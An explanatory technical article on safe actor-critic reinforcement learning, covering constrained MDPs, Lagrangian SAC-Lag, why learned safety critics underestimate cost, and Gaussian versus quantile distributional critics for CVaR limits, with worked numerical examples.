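# Safe actor-critic reinforcement learning with distributional and worst-case safety critics

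## What is a safety critic, and what is it asked to predict?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes a state (a robot's sensor readings, say), takes an action, and receives a number, the reward, along with the next state. The agent's policy is the rule that gives each action a probability in each state. Training changes the policy to increase the total reward over an episode, which is one run from start to finish. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number at each step, the safety cost, and a limit on how much of it the agent may accumulate. A safety critic is a neural network that estimates how much cost the agent will accumulate if it takes a given action in a given state and then follows its policy.

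The word "critic" comes from actor-critic methods, which train two kinds of network together. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates how much reward will follow a given action, so the actor can learn from single steps without waiting for the episode to end. Safe actor-critic methods have one critic for reward and another for cost.

These methods also differ in which data they learn from. An on-policy method learns only from episodes that the current policy has just produced, and then discards them. An off-policy method stores every step in a replay buffer and keeps training on it, including steps taken by much older versions of the policy. It therefore needs far fewer new samples, which can mean fewer accidents where collecting data is dangerous. *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022) uses off-policy learning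 for this reason. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) point out in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* that most safe methods are nevertheless on-policy, because each update can enforce the limit directly when the policy being trained also collects the data. An off-policy method must rely on its safety critic to evaluate a policy that did not produce most of the data.

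### The constrained problem

The standard formal statement is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. It consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, a reward function r(s, a), a separate cost function c(s, a), and a cost limit d. The sum of the costs over an episode is the cost-return. It is a random quantity, because chance enters through both the environment and the policy. With J_r(π) for the expected return of a policy π and J_c(π) for its expected cost-return, the problem is:

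maximise J_r(π) over all policies π, subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019), the paper that introduced OpenAI's *Safety Gym* benchmark suite, gives two reasons not to simply subtract a fixed penalty from the reward and run an ordinary algorithm. First, nobody can tell before training what size of penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If it is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, a fixed penalty does not account for the need to stay safe during training. The paper adds that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, below which a further drop in cost no longer makes the system meaningfully safer, and the limit d expresses this point.

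Ray and colleagues discuss the objection that somebody still has to write the cost function, so specification errors may move from the reward into the cost. They answer that cost functions could also be learned from human data, and that a learned constraint such as "do not strike a human" should transfer between tasks better than a learned reward. Whether c is handwritten or learned, a safety critic can only predict the harms that c includes.

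### The benchmark tasks

Most of the experiments use simulated robots. In Safety Gym, a robot (the simple Point, the wheeled Car or the four-legged Doggo) has to reach a goal, press the right button or push a box, with a new random layout in every episode. The obstacles are hazards (forbidden areas), fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. By default, a step has a cost of 1 if it involves an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. A name such as PointGoal1 gives the robot, task and difficulty level. The successor suite, *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), also has velocity tasks, in which a simulated body earns more reward by moving faster but incurs cost for its speed.

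Ji and colleagues set a cost limit of 25 per episode. Without a limit, PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a common on-policy algorithm) averaged a cost of about 48 on PointGoal1, 399 on CarButton1 and 944 on the velocity task with the Ant robot. Raw cost figures from different papers are often not comparable, because papers define costs and set limits differently. For velocity tasks, *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) uses the robot's speed as the cost, whereas Li and colleagues assign a cost of 1 to each step above a speed threshold and allow 5 in 1,000 steps.

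### From a limit to a weight

Gradient methods are good at maximising one number and have no natural way to respect a side condition. The usual remedy folds the condition into the objective with a Lagrange multiplier, a weight λ ≥ 0:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d).

For a fixed policy, the worst value of L is the lowest it can reach as λ varies. If the policy keeps to the limit, the bracketed term is zero or negative, so L is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals the expected return. If the policy breaks the limit, the bracketed term is positive, and L falls to minus infinity as λ grows. The policy that maximises this worst value therefore has the highest expected return among those that keep to the limit, so it solves the original problem.

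Practical algorithms alternate small steps, updating the policy to increase L and λ to decrease it, instead of fully solving the inner problem. This amounts to treating the problem in its dual form, min over λ of max over π. Swapping the min and max can change the optimal value in general, but Paternain and colleagues proved in 2019 that it does not for this problem under certain assumptions.

### One round of SAC-Lag

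The usual off-policy baseline is SAC-Lag, which builds on soft actor-critic (SAC; Haarnoja et al., 2018). SAC gives the policy a bonus for randomness so that it keeps exploring. Ha et al. (2020) added a Lagrange multiplier for limits on single time steps, and the method extends easily to a limit on the expected cost-return.

In each round, the agent acts in the environment and stores the state s, action a, reward r, cost c and next state s′ in a replay buffer. The algorithm then draws a random batch of these records and makes three updates.

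**Critic update.** For each record, the algorithm samples a new action a′ from the current policy at s′ and computes a target, y = c + γ Q_c(s′, a′). Here c is the step's cost, Q_c is the safety critic, and γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that makes distant costs count less. The algorithm then adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between Q_c(s, a) and y. For example, if the step's cost is 1, γ is 0.99 and the critic predicts 2.0 from the next state, the target is 2.98, so a current prediction of 2.4 moves up. Because the target depends on the critic's own later predictions, the algorithm computes it with a slowly updated copy of the network to keep learning stable. The reward critics learn in the same way.

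**Actor update.** The policy changes so as to make the average of

β log π(a|s) − Q_r(s, a) + λ Q_c(s, a)

smaller, where Q_r is the reward critic and β the weight on randomness. The multiplier works as an exchange rate. At λ = 2, one unit of predicted cost weighs as much as two units of predicted reward.

**Multiplier update.** With a step size η, λ becomes

max(0, λ + η (average of Q_c − d)).

If the critic predicts 3.1 on average against a limit of 2.5, and η is 0.1, λ rises by 0.06. If the prediction is below the limit, λ falls.

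The multiplier update uses only the critic's predicted cost, not measured episode costs. This makes accuracy more important for the safety critic than for the reward critic. Wu and colleagues observe that a reward critic can still improve the policy when its values are far off, provided it ranks the actions correctly. The safety critic's values must themselves be accurate because the update compares them with a fixed limit. If the true cost is just above the limit and the estimate is just below it, λ moves in the wrong direction, and the policy then trains with the wrong weight on cost. In their experiments, SAC-Lag's critic predicted much less cost than the policy incurred.

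### What the limit becomes after discounting

The multiplier update compares the critic's prediction, a discounted sum of costs, with an undiscounted limit d, such as "25 per episode". At γ = 0.99, a cost 100 steps ahead is multiplied by 0.37, so the critic's predictions are far smaller than episode totals, and d must be reduced to match.

Yang and colleagues make the conversion by supposing that the cost arrives evenly. An episode of T steps that uses up the limit exactly then costs d/T at each step, and the discounted sum is (d/T)(1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(T−1)). Summing the series gives the discounted limit:

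d (1 − γ^T) / ((1 − γ) T).

For d = 25, T = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, the term γ^T is negligible and the result is 25 / (0.01 × 1,000), or about 2.5.

Cost does not arrive evenly in practice, as they acknowledge. Discounted to the first step, 25 consecutive unsafe steps add up to about 22 if they start the episode and almost nothing if they end it. Their defence is that training treats every state in the replay buffer as a starting point, not just the first. This is a fair defence for the mean. In an average over all the steps of an episode, each unit of cost counts once from every step before it, with weights that add up to nearly 1/(1 − γ) = 100 unless the cost falls early. Twenty-five units in a 1,000-step episode therefore give an average of 25 × 100 / 1,000 = 2.5, however they are clustered. The argument does not extend to bad outcomes, because the costs of the worst stretches of a few hundred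 steps are not just the costs of the worst episodes scaled down.

### What a limit on the mean lets through

An agent can be unsafe, in a sense most people would care about, even when its critic is perfectly accurate. Suppose a policy's last ten episodes cost 0, 0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 10, 20, 60 and 100. The average is 20, so the policy meets a limit of 25 and the multiplier falls. But two of the ten episodes went over the limit, and one of them reached four times the limit.

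Quantiles describe such a spread. The quantile at level τ is the cost that a fraction τ of the episodes does not exceed. Here the 0.8-quantile is 20, since eight of the ten episodes cost 20 or less. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which Rockafellar and Uryasev developed in finance in 2000, looks past a quantile and averages what lies beyond. CVaR at risk level α is the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes:

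- At α = 1 it covers all ten episodes and equals the plain mean, 20.
- At α = 0.5 it covers the worst five: (5 + 10 + 20 + 60 + 100) / 5 = 39.
- At α = 0.2 it covers the worst two: (60 + 100) / 2 = 80.

A smaller α is therefore more cautious. (Textbooks often write CVaR as the expected cost given that the cost reaches the (1 − α)-quantile. With only ten lumpy outcomes that wording would let the episode of 20 into the α = 0.2 group and give 60. For a smooth distribution the two definitions agree.)

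A tail constraint limits the CVaR of the cost instead of its mean, as in Yang and colleagues' Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic. With d = 25, the policy above satisfies the constraint at α = 1 but violates it at α = 0.5. Yang and colleagues use CVaR because a limit on the mean doesn't limit how much costs vary. If two policies both satisfy the mean limit, the algorithm selects the one with the higher return, even if its costs vary far more.

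The gap also appears in real benchmark runs, though it is smaller than in the made-up numbers. The same authors tested a version of PPO with a Lagrange multiplier on PointGoal1, with a cost limit of 25. The mean cost was 24.5, inside the limit, but the CVaR at 0.5 was 30.1. That CVaR pools 1,000 episodes from ten separately trained policies, so some of the spread may come from differences between training runs rather than variation within any one policy.

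### Two kinds of uncertainty

The ten costs differ because the world and the policy are random: layouts change, the policy samples its actions, and a gremlin turns left or right. This is outcome randomness, or aleatoric uncertainty. More data improves the estimate of the cost distribution but does not remove the randomness. After a million episodes, the designer might know that exactly one episode in ten has a cost of 100, but the next one could still have that cost.

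Estimation (epistemic) uncertainty comes from too little data or a poor fit. For example, an agent may never have entered a corridor where every crossing has a cost of exactly 40. The outcome isn't random, but the critic's prediction is a guess and may well be 3. Enough crossings would remove this uncertainty.

A distributional critic addresses outcome randomness by predicting the whole distribution of the cost-return, so it can distinguish a steady 20 from a mixture of 0s and 100s. It doesn't specifically guard against the error in the corridor, where it may predict a narrow distribution around 3. Ensembles address that problem by training several critics on the same data from different random starting weights. Where the critics disagree, there is probably little data. Wu and colleagues deliberately raise the estimate by adding a multiple of that disagreement to the average prediction. The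 result is still based on a mean, so if ordinary critics all agree on 20, the ensemble can't reveal that an episode may cost 100.

In practice the two kinds are hard to separate, because rare bad outcomes also have the fewest examples. In the list above, CVaR at 0.2 is the average of only two episodes. If the worst episode had a cost of 200 instead of 100, the mean would rise by 10 and the CVaR by 50. Li and colleagues address both kinds by training several critics that each predict quantiles of the cost-return, then measuring how far the critics disagree about each quantile separately.

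## Why do learned cost estimates come out too low?

In the corridor example, the critic might predict a cost of 3 when the true cost was 40. Safety critics tend to underestimate cost, so their errors don't average out over many states as random errors roughly would. The main reason for this underestimation bias is that the policy uses the critic's estimates to choose its actions.

### Choosing the lowest of several noisy estimates

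Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, described how a learner that picks the action with the highest estimated reward value systematically overestimates that value. Cost estimates come out too low for a similar reason, because the policy favors actions with low estimated cost.

Suppose a state has ten available actions, each with a true cost of 20. The critic's estimate for each action is 20 plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. Each estimate is right on average, but the policy picks the action with the lowest estimate. The lowest of ten estimates is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, or about 12.3. If the limit is 15, this average estimate is below the limit, while the chosen action's true cost of 20 is a third over it. Averaging over many states doesn't remove the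 error, because the policy picks the lowest estimate in each one.

In symbols, if ε_a is the zero-mean error for action a, then

E[min over a of (Q_c(s, a) + ε_a)] ≤ min over a of Q_c(s, a).

The size of the gap depends on how noisy the estimates are and how many actions are compared. With a standard deviation of 2.5, the expected lowest estimate is about 16.2, which is at least on the correct side of the limit. With the original standard deviation of 5 but two actions instead of ten, it is 17.2. The shape of the error distribution matters less. For errors spread evenly between −ε and ε over m actions, *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) gives Thrun and Schwartz's upper bound on the bias in a training target as γε(m − 1)/(m + 1). With ten actions, γ = 0.99 and a standard deviation of 5, this bound is about 7.0, close to the 7.7 for normally distributed errors.

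Two assumptions make the bias in this example especially large. The first is that all the actions have the same true value, which *Averaged-DQN* (2016) explains is the only case where the bias reaches its bound. If one action cost 20 and the other nine cost 60, errors of this size would almost never change the choice, and the bias would practically vanish. The second is that the errors are independent. A neural network's errors for similar actions tend to rise and fall together, and an error that all ten actions share does not change which one has the lowest estimate.

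The underestimate arises from using the same estimate both to select an action and to evaluate it. If a second critic with independent errors evaluated the first critic's choice, its expected estimate would be 20. According to *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025), Double Q-learning uses this separation to reduce the bias for rewards. But real critics are never fully independent. In *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) separated the two steps using two actors and two critics and still found some overestimation. They point out that the critics learn from the same replay buffer and from each other's predictions.

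### From a minimum to a gradient step

The critic's target in SAC-Lag uses an action sampled from the policy, and the policy changes only slightly at each update. SAC-Lag never computes a minimum over actions, so the argument may not apply to it.

Fujimoto and colleagues proved that it does for rewards, for deterministic policies (one action per state) and small steps. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, turned the proof around for cost. Call the policy after a small step that reduces the critic's estimate π_est. Call the policy after an equally small step that reduces the true cost π_true, which nobody can compute in practice. The critic's estimate for π_est is no higher than for π_true, because the first step went in the direction that lowers the estimate fastest. By the same reasoning, the true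 cost of π_est is no lower than that of π_true. If the critic also doesn't overestimate the cost of π_true on average, everything lines up:

estimate(π_est) ≤ estimate(π_true) ≤ true cost(π_true) ≤ true cost(π_est).

So the critic predicts no more cost than the new policy incurs, and generally less. The proof has to assume the middle inequality, because a critic that starts well above the true cost can stay above it after the step. The proof gives the direction of the bias but not its size. Fujimoto and colleagues accept that the error from one update may be minimal, but they worry about what happens over many updates.

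### How bootstrapping spreads the error

A safety critic is trained by bootstrapping, which means its target includes its own prediction for the next state. If that prediction is too low, the target is too low, and the error passes back to the current state and then to the states before it.

Suppose every backup (one such step from a next state to the current one) adds a further error of −0.05. After one backup the total is −0.05, and after two it is −0.05 − 0.99 × 0.05, or about −0.1. After 100 it is −3.2, and it tends towards

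−0.05 / (1 − 0.99) = −5.

Fujimoto and colleagues derive the general form for rewards, in which the critic learns the expected return minus the discounted sum of later errors. In this example, the critic's estimates are what they would be if each step's cost were 0.05 lower.

An error of −5 is large compared with the usual discounted limit of about 2.5. A policy with a true discounted cost of 7.5 would appear to be exactly at the limit. If its costs were spread evenly, they would total 75 per episode. A lower discount factor wouldn't help in itself. At γ = 0.975, which Li and colleagues used for their navigation tasks, the accumulated error tends to −2, but the discounted limit also shrinks, from 2.5 to 1. The error is still twice the limit because the error per backup is 0.05 and the limit allows a cost of only 0.025 per step.

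Errors of both signs would partly cancel along the way. Selection is what gives them a common sign.

The policy moves towards actions with low estimated costs. When the agent takes an action whose estimate is too low, the replay buffer records the actual cost, which helps correct the estimate. But the agent has to incur the cost first, and the policy may then move on to another action whose cost is underestimated. Overestimates are less dangerous and may last longer, since the policy avoids actions with high estimated costs and so collects little data about them.

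### What a low estimate does to the multiplier

A safety critic has to predict the size of the cost accurately as well as rank actions correctly. Subtracting 0.3 from all of its predictions doesn't change the actor update for a given λ, because the differences between actions stay the same, but it does change the multiplier update. If the discounted limit is 2.5, the true average is 2.7 and the critic predicts 2.4, then with a step size of 0.1, λ falls by 0.01 each round when it should rise by 0.02. Because λ accumulates the gap between the prediction and the limit, a persistent error adds up over the rounds instead of averaging out.

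Wu and colleagues describe the extreme case of this sensitivity, in which an algorithm solves for λ exactly instead of taking small steps. The best λ would then be infinite whenever the estimated cost exceeded the limit and zero otherwise. An error of any size could flip λ from one extreme to the other if the estimated and true costs lay on opposite sides of the limit.

With small steps, λ can settle only where the average predicted cost equals the limit. If the critic's predictions are consistently 0.5 too low, the true discounted cost at that point is 3.0, or 30 per episode against a limit of 25, even though the predicted cost in the training log would match the limit exactly.

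The argument is weaker when the cost limit is slack. Wu and colleagues state it for λ above zero, because at λ = 0 the actor ignores cost and so doesn't select for low cost estimates. In an extension of the ten-action example, the actions also have equal true rewards, and the reward estimates have independent errors with standard deviation 5. If the policy picks the action with the highest estimated reward minus λ times estimated cost, the expected error in that action's cost estimate is −7.7 × λ/√(1 + λ²), which grows in magnitude as λ rises.

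| λ | Expected cost estimate for the chosen action (true cost 20) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 |
| 0.1 | 19.2 |
| 0.5 | 16.6 |
| 1 | 14.6 |
| 2 | 13.1 |
| 10 | 12.3 |

At λ = 0.1 the bias is under 1. With a limit of 15, λ would stop rising at about 0.86, where the estimated cost reaches 15, even though every available action has a cost of 20. With an accurate critic, λ would keep rising, and the designer could at least see that no action meets the limit.

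This mechanism therefore causes little bias when maximizing reward alone keeps the policy far below its limit. The bias grows as the limit begins to bind, which is when the estimate matters most. Gao and colleagues expect underestimation mainly while the policy is breaking the limit, because that is when the algorithms they study update the policy to reduce predicted cost.

### Direct measurements of the bias

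Researchers measure the bias by pausing training, running the current policy for many episodes, and comparing the average discounted cost with the critic's prediction. Wu and colleagues (2024) found that SAC-Lag underestimates cost in two example tasks, using 100 episodes for each measurement. They plotted the gap over training but did not give its size in a table.

Gao and colleagues made the same comparison in 2025 for two on-policy methods, using 1,000 episodes per measurement. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO, 2017) keeps each new policy close to the last one, where its approximation of the cost should hold. PID Lagrangian (2020) adjusts λ using the current excess over the limit and its trend, as well as the accumulated excess. The cost critics of both methods consistently and significantly underestimated costs in several environments, though Gao and colleagues also show these results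 only as curves.

The second result means that stale data can't be the whole explanation, because CPO and PID Lagrangian don't train on a replay buffer of data from old policies. Wu and colleagues argue that off-policy learning makes the bias worse, because the mismatch between the stored data and the current policy increases the critic's errors. That is plausible, but neither study compared on-policy and off-policy critics on the same tasks, so the size of the effect is unknown.

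Low cost estimates probably cause harm differently in on-policy methods. As Li and colleagues note, these methods can compare measured episode costs with the limit directly, so a critic that underestimates cost need not distort λ. It can still distort the policy if its errors are uneven. Gao and colleagues describe how the policy then adopts actions with high reward and high cost because they appear safe.

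A gap between predicted and measured cost can have several causes. A further test by Gao and colleagues gives some support to the selection argument. They gave PID Lagrangian two cost critics and used the higher of the two estimates, which reduced the underestimation on PointGoal1 and CarGoal1 but did not eliminate it. They attribute the remainder to correlation between the two networks. Some of it may also come from something other than selection.

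### When the costly events are missing from the data

A critic's cost estimate can be too low even when the policy has no choice to make. Suppose each crossing has a 1 in 100 chance of a collision, and a collision costs 100, so the expected cost of crossing is 1. After 50 crossings, there is a 61% chance that the agent has had no collisions, and a critic that fits this record perfectly will predict a cost of 0. In the other 39% of cases, the average recorded cost is 2 or more. These estimates average out to the correct value over many training runs, but most individual agents' estimates would be too low.

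Selection makes the underestimate worse. With ten such crossings to choose from, at least one will almost certainly have had no failures in 50 attempts, and training will shift the policy toward it.

A critic's initial values can also make its cost estimates too low. Costs in these benchmarks are never negative, and Gao and colleagues observe that a critic's random initial value is likely to be below the true cost in high-cost regions. In their analysis of a simple table of values, each update removes a fixed fraction of the initial error, so estimates for rarely visited states keep most of it. With a step size of 0.1 and perfectly accurate targets, an estimate that starts at 0 for a true cost of 40 reaches only about 16 after five updates.

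Gao and colleagues also point to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on new data. Once a policy learns to avoid a hazard, it stops producing examples of it, so the critic's cost estimate for the hazard may drift down until a later policy returns to it.

Wu and colleagues deliberately raised their ensemble's cost estimate, and their results suggest that sparse costs contribute to underestimation. Early in training, the estimate was above the true cost on the Hopper velocity task, where every step has a cost, as intended, but not on PointButton2, where only unsafe interactions have a cost. They attribute this to sparse costs making the values harder to learn. Part of the problem is probably that all the critics train on the same records, so if accidents are missing from those records, the critics can all produce similar estimates that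 are too low. Li and colleagues also found early underestimation on sparse-cost navigation tasks, and in 2026 they called it the major bottleneck on those tasks, ahead of how the agent explores.

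## How can a critic learn the whole distribution of future cost?

Calculating CVaR requires the distribution of the cost-return, not just its mean. The replay buffer doesn't provide that distribution directly, because it stores single steps rather than complete episodes from the current policy. Distributional critics therefore bootstrap, as SAC-Lag's critic does, but they build the target from a predicted distribution for the next state instead of a predicted mean.

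### The distributional Bellman equation

Let Z(s, a) be the discounted cost-return when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Z is random, and its mean is the Q_c of an ordinary safety critic. The distributional Bellman equation is

Z(s, a) =ᴰ c(s, a) + γ Z(s′, a′),

where s′ is the random next state and a′ is the action that the policy samples there. The D above the equals sign means that the two sides have the same probability distribution. They need not be equal on any one occasion, just as two fair dice have the same distribution but usually show different numbers.

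Suppose a step costs 1 and leads with equal probability to a state whose future cost is always 0 or to one whose future cost is always 10. At γ = 0.99, the equation gives a cost-return of 1 or 10.9, each with probability one half. An ordinary critic would estimate only the mean, 5.95.

Training also needs a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The usual choice is the Wasserstein distance, which compares the quantiles of the two distributions at each level and averages the gaps:

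W₁(u, v) = ∫₀¹ |F_u⁻¹(τ) − F_v⁻¹(τ)| dτ,

where F⁻¹(τ) is the quantile at level τ. Compare a steady cost of 20 with a cost that is 0 in 80% of episodes and 100 in the rest. The means are equal, but the distance is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 80 = 32.

This distance also explains why bootstrapping can work for distributions. If we apply the equation to two different guesses about Z, adding the same cost to both leaves the distance between them unchanged, and multiplying by γ shrinks it. The largest distance over all states and actions therefore falls to at most γ times its previous value with each update. After 100 updates at γ = 0.99, at most 37% of it remains. With repeated updates, every starting guess converges to the same distribution. *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression* (Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues, 2025) proves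 a result of this kind for a cost update that includes CVaR. The guarantee assumes exact updates, but a neural network can only approximate them and needs a finite description of each distribution.

### The Gaussian critic

The simplest approach is to model the distribution as a bell curve, so the critic has to learn only a mean and a variance. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov, 2019) introduced this kind of critic for rewards and tested it on simulated left turns and motorway merges. Yang and colleagues adapted it to cost, using one network for the mean and another for the variance.

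The mean follows the ordinary Bellman equation. Squaring c + γZ(s′, a′), averaging, and subtracting the squared mean gives the recursion for the variance V:

V(s, a) = c² + 2γc E[Q_c(s′, a′)] + γ² E[V(s′, a′)] + γ² E[Q_c(s′, a′)²] − Q_c(s, a)².

If the mean is exact, most of this cancels and leaves

V(s, a) = γ² (E[V(s′, a′)] + Var[Q_c(s′, a′)]).

The first term is the randomness that remains after the next step, and the second comes from not knowing which next state the agent will reach. In the example above, the first term is zero and the second is 25, so V is about 24.5 and the standard deviation is 4.95.

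An error in the predicted mean causes an error in the variance target. For a single record, the full recursion gives a variance target of y² − Q_c(s, a)² + γ²V(s′, a′), where y is the target for the mean. If the cost-return is always 20 but the mean network predicts 19, then with y = 20 and V(s′, a′) = 0, the variance target is 400 − 361 = 39. This implies a standard deviation of over 6, when the true one is 0. If the network predicts 21, the target is 400 − 441 = −41, even though a variance can't be negative.

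The networks learn by reducing the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between prediction and target. For two bell curves with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, this is simply

(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)².

The mean network minimises the first part and the variance network the second.

The attraction of the Gaussian is that CVaR then has a closed form:

CVaR at α = mean + [φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) / α] × standard deviation,

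where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ its quantile function. At α = 0.1 the factor in brackets is about 1.755, so a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10 give a CVaR of about 37.5. At α = 0.5 the factor is 0.80, and at α = 1 it is zero, which leaves the mean.

Tang and colleagues (2019) incorrectly give the factor as φ(α)/Φ(α), without the inverse. This expression never exceeds 0.80, however small α becomes, so an implementation that uses it is never more cautious than the correct formula at α = 0.5. Yang and colleagues give the correct version.

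### The quantile critic

A quantile critic predicts the quantiles of the cost-return at many levels, without assuming a shape for the distribution. Its quantile regression loss for level τ is τ times the size of the error if the prediction is below the outcome, and 1 − τ times that size if it is above.

The ten episode costs used earlier (0, 0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 10, 20, 60 and 100) show why minimising this loss yields a quantile. With τ = 0.75 and a prediction of 15, the three outcomes above the prediction pull it up by a total of 3 × 0.75 = 2.25, while the seven below pull it down by 7 × 0.25 = 1.75, so the prediction rises. At 30, the upward pull is 1.5 and the downward pull is 2, so the prediction falls. It settles at 20, the 0.75-quantile. Because only the number of outcomes on each side matters, replacing the 100 with 1,000 would change nothing at this level, though it would change the top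 quantiles.

The critic uses the next state's predicted quantiles as outcomes because it has no complete episodes to learn from. For each stored step, the algorithm multiplies these quantiles by γ, adds the step's cost, and treats the results as a sample of outcomes. It then compares each quantile predicted for the current state with every outcome in the sample.

Quantile critics differ in how they choose the quantile levels. QR-DQN (2018) fixes them in advance. The implicit quantile network (IQN, 2018) takes the level as an extra input and trains on randomly sampled levels, so one network can return the quantile at any level. A third method, FQF (2019), learns which levels to use. Yang and colleagues chose IQN. They note that FQF should approximate the distribution better in theory, but that IQN had done better in experiments and has fewer settings to tune.

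Both designs remain in use. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, train an IQN cost critic, while Li and colleagues and *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (2026) use K evenly spaced levels at (i − ½)/K. A fixed grid has no estimate for quantiles above its highest level, which is 0.984 when K = 32. If an action leads to a cost of 100 in 1% of attempts and no cost otherwise, the correct quantile is 0 at all 32 levels, so even a perfectly trained critic would predict no cost, although the true CVaR at α = 0.1 is 10. An IQN critic can return the quantile at 0.995, but it has only a few examples in every thousand from which to learn that value.

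Most implementations also smooth the loss. The gradient of the plain quantile loss does not shrink as the error shrinks, which makes training jittery near the right answer. The Huber version uses a squared error wherever the error is smaller than a threshold κ. Squared errors favour averages over quantiles, so the smoothing can bias the distribution. Suppose the cost is 100 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 0. If κ were larger than every error, the predicted 0.9-quantile would be 32 instead of 0 and the predicted 0.975-quantile would be 67 instead of 100, making the spread too narrow. At κ = 1 the effect is far smaller on costs of that size, but 1 is not small compared with a discounted limit of 2.5. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the bias, cite a correction proposed by Rowland and colleagues in 2019, and leave its effect on safety for later work.

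To estimate CVaR from a quantile critic, the algorithm samples levels between 1 − α and 1 and averages the critic's predictions at those levels. With a fixed grid, it averages the top fraction α of the quantiles. The critic still has to learn the whole range of levels, because the middling outcomes of a bad next state may be among the worst outcomes of the current state.

### Where the bell curve fails

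Take an action that leads to a cost of 100 with probability 0.05 and otherwise to no cost. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 21.8. A Gaussian critic that has learned both numbers perfectly produces these estimates:

| α | True CVaR | CVaR from the Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 22 |
| 0.2 | 25 | 36 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 43 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 50 |

At α = 0.05, the worst outcomes all cost 100, but the Gaussian estimate is half that, so an agent with a limit of 60 would treat the action as safe. At α = 0.5, the Gaussian estimate is more than double the true figure. More data doesn't help, because the mean and variance are already exact. The Gaussian also puts 41% of its probability on negative costs, which can't occur.

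Yang and colleagues built two versions of a small game called SpyGame to test this. On each mission, a spy chooses a risk level a between 0 and 1, gains information (the reward) and leaves traces (the cost). The cost is uniform between 0.5a and 1.5a, and riskier missions bring more reward on average. In the unimodal version, every spy completes 100 missions, so the total cost is a sum of many independent amounts and is close to Gaussian. In the bimodal version, a spy whose average reward over the first five missions is 0.15 or less has to retire, which splits the total costs into a low group and a high group. The cost limit is 25 in the unimodal version and 15 in the bimodal one. They trained both critics for 30,000 steps and ran each final policy for 10,000 episodes.

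With a limit on the mean, the two critics gave nearly the same result in both games. With a limit on CVaR at α = 0.1, both policies stayed within the limit in the unimodal game, and the one trained with the quantile critic used more of the allowed cost. In the bimodal game, only the policy trained with the Gaussian critic exceeded the CVaR limit. When α was varied in the bimodal game, the Gaussian version was safe only for α between 0.7 and 1, and it became steadily less safe as α fell below 0.7. The quantile version was safe at every α tested, but at small α its costs were further below the limit than necessary.

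The result supports the quantile critic, but the game's rules make the explanation less simple than the table above suggests. Even a spy who takes no risk passes the five-mission check 77.5% of the time, so early retirement produces a minority of low-cost episodes rather than high-cost ones. A Gaussian fitted to such totals would normally overestimate the upper tail, so something else probably contributed to the violation, perhaps the errors in learned variance described above.

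### Confidently wrong distributions

A quantile critic avoids the error that comes from assuming a shape for the cost distribution, but it is still subject to learning errors. Bootstrapping still spreads underestimates of cost from one state to another. Action selection may make the underestimation even worse than before, because the policy now favours actions with a low predicted CVaR, and a tail average is usually noisier than a mean.

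A learned distribution can also have a convincing spread that matches nothing in the environment. *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (Prasad, 2026) tested this for reward critics in three MinAtar games, which are simplified Atari games. Prasad searched for states where the critic predicted a trade-off in risk between the two actions with the highest predicted means, with neither action better at every quantile. Prasad then restarted the game from saved copies of the state, 2,000 times for each action, and compared the actual returns with the predictions.

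Across QR-DQN, IQN and an older method called C51, the measured returns refuted between 40% and 95% of the strongest predicted trade-offs and confirmed almost none. For QR-DQN, the refuted share was 79%, compared with 81% when the predictions were shuffled randomly among the states, so the critic was no better than chance at locating risk. Neither training and combining several critics nor recalibrating the predicted spread fixed the problem.

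The same test confirmed 97% of predictions in a control environment, a corridor where the agent could see the size of each gamble. Quantile critics can therefore learn risk that is large and visible. The MinAtar games seem to contain little risk that depends on which of the two actions the agent takes, and the critics' spread there was mostly an artefact of training. Prasad's results concern rewards in small games with a handful of actions, so the percentages don't transfer to safety critics. But the check would work for cost in any simulator that can restart from a saved state, provided the copies don't share a random seed. They did share one in Prasad's first attempt, so every restart replayed the same future and all the predicted risk looked false.

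### Estimating a tail from few samples

Even with real outcomes as targets, the top quantiles are the hardest to learn. NS, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory*, start from a standard result. With N samples, the variance of an estimated quantile at level τ is approximately

τ(1 − τ) / (N f²),

where f is the probability density at that quantile. Rare outcomes have a low density, and because f is squared this outweighs the small factor 1 − τ. For exponentially distributed costs with a mean of 20, the variance is 400τ / (N(1 − τ)). The 0.99-quantile then needs 99 times as many samples as the median for the same precision.

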